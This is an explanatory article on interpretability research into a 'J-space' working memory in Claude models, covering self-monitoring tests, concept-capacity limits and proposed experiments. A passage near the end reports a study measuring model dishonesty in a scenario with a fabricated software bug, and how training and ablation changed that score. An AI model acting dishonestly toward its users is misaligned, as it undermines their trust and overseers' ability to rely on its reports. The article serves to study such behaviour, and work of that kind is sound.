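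This is better evidence of self-representation, because the new conversation didn't say which option the model preferred. But the signal did not lead the model to correct itself. It went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%.

In the third test, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept appeared in the readout anyway, and so did words that suggest failure.

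| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The finished model may have detected its own failure, but the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes for comparison. The instruction alone might produce the words, since many texts describe how hard it is not to think of something. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. Removing the forbidden concept from the state while keeping the instruction would help settle this, because a real failure signal should then weaken.

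The readout limits all three tests because it lists words without showing how they relate. If "answer" and "wrong" are both active, the model may be representing that its own answer is wrong, that the user's answer is wrong, or that the conversation is about wrong answers. The model may represent these relations in a form the J-lens can't show.

Dehaene and Naccache see the results as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They recommend testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. These are close to the summary facts a small self-model would need.

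### Comparing 25 with the load limit

The example network can keep roughly 60 to 80 active features readable at a width of 4,096. The figure of 25 active directions measures something different, so although it is well below that limit, the two numbers can't be compared directly.

Anthropic does not publish the width of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the same formula, a network three times as wide as the example could keep about 170 active features readable. The standards also differ, since the load limit requires a fully correct list of active features, while the J-space count ends where adding another direction explains no more than chance would.

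The load limit applies to all active features, but the 25 directions include only those that the J-lens names. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the 25 directions each have strength 1 and together make up 10% of the state's total squared strength. The rest then causes as much interference as another 225 features of strength 1, which brings the effective load to 250. If the model has 100,000 tokens, the formula for reading one group among other activity allows a total load of about 76 at a width of 4,096. A load of 250 would need a width of about 13,000.

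This calculation treats everything outside the J-space as random interference, which is probably too pessimistic. Some of it may lie along a few dominant directions that later layers can avoid, such as those for dense features. But the calculation shows that 25 directions could be well within the limit or close to it, depending on what else is active.

### Why so few concepts are active

The number of concepts a model is ready to voice may be small because of interference, or because making a concept available to many parts of the network at once takes resources. Training may also have done little to reward keeping more concepts ready, or the definition of the J-space may leave out most of the concepts that are ready. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

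| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Interference | The number of active concepts rises with width and falls when other activity gets stronger |
| Cost of broadcasting | At the same width, fewer concepts are active when more components have to read each one |
| What training rewarded | The number rises at the same width when a task requires more concepts |
| The definition | The number rises when the lens includes phrases and concepts without names |

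The word lists are evidence that interference is not the whole explanation. They contain one or two unrelated words per layer, far fewer than the load formula allows even in a crowded state. A transformer also has little need to keep earlier words active, since attention can retrieve them from their own positions. The model may drop them because they are no longer useful at the current position rather than for lack of room.

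However, counting only the top 25 words in the model's readout affects this result. After the model had read only "shark", its readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Related words like these can push an earlier list word out of the top 25 even if later layers could still read it. Gurnee and colleagues found the same general pattern with other cutoffs, but the exact numbers varied.

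The main evidence for broadcasting is how strongly the rest of the network responds to J-lens directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified them about ten times as much as random directions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), about a hundred times as many components in some parts of the network read from or write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary ones. The researchers also identified attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that were especially good at copying J-space content between token positions. Switching off the top 1% of them cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

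Wide broadcasting could limit the number of active concepts because each would also disturb many components that don't need it at that moment. But nobody has measured this effect. The evidence for broadcasting may be partly a selection effect. Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens selects directions with a large effect on later output, so it is not very surprising that they have unusually wide influence. Gurnee and colleagues found similarly strong amplification for some sparse-autoencoder features, but they used the lens to choose those features, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

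Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the shared directions differently in his part of the commentary. If many circuits write and read the same concept, they must all use the same direction for it. Training could settle on one near the direction for saying the word, since that is the same in every text. A concept that only one circuit reads doesn't need a shared direction. This could explain why some concepts never enter the J-space, but it doesn't explain why so few concepts are active at once.

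The line-length experiment supports the explanation based on training, or at least on what a task requires. The model already had the information, but numbers entered the J-space only when a question required them. Training can also directly change what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when it was interrupted during a task and asked to do so. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations that included a software bug fabricated in an earlier turn.

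After this training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space, and the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 of the related directions raised the score to 0.22. Training therefore changed which concepts were active without changing the network's width, and these concepts affected what the model did. The researchers did not test whether more concepts could be active at once.

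The definition excludes concepts without a single-token name, but Gurnee and colleagues chose the limit of 25 because their measurements levelled off there. The J-space's small share of the variation probably has more to do with which directions the J-lens contains than with how many it can use. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders also used few directions at a time, but they explained most of the variation outside the dominant direction. They learned their directions to reconstruct the state, whereas the J-lens includes only directions tied to tokens.

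### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The comparison across widths proposed for injected concepts would also test interference here, ideally using models with the same training data and tokens. Researchers could instead add random activity outside the J-space of a single model. If interference is close to the limit, a little more should stop the model from reporting some concepts it could report before.

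Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could think about two concepts at once when asked, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. To test whether training affects this limit, researchers could train a model of fixed width on questions that require several unrelated concepts at the same token. If the model learned to hold more concepts without loss elsewhere, the original limit came from training, not width. If every added concept displaced another, a limit on capacity would be more likely.

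The limit that broadcasting places on the number of active concepts is harder to isolate, because components that read one concept usually read others too. Researchers could train small networks, controlling how many components need each concept while holding the width and total activity constant. The number of active concepts should fall as more components need each one.

The definition is easier to test. Researchers could add directions for phrases and for features found by sparse autoencoders, then count again. They should merge directions that stand for the same concept, since synonyms would raise the count without adding concepts. They should also check that the new directions affect what the model reports, because otherwise they would be counting features in general.

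Models with published widths would be the best place to start, and the method partly works on at least one of them. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to build the lens. Swapping J-lens directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the layers divided less cleanly into stages. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of the model's limited abilities or mistakes in the replication. Nanda accepts that models have an internal working memory but isn't convinced of every detail of its structure. His team did not repeat the capacity measurements, so the capacity figure of about 25 still comes only from Anthropic's own models.
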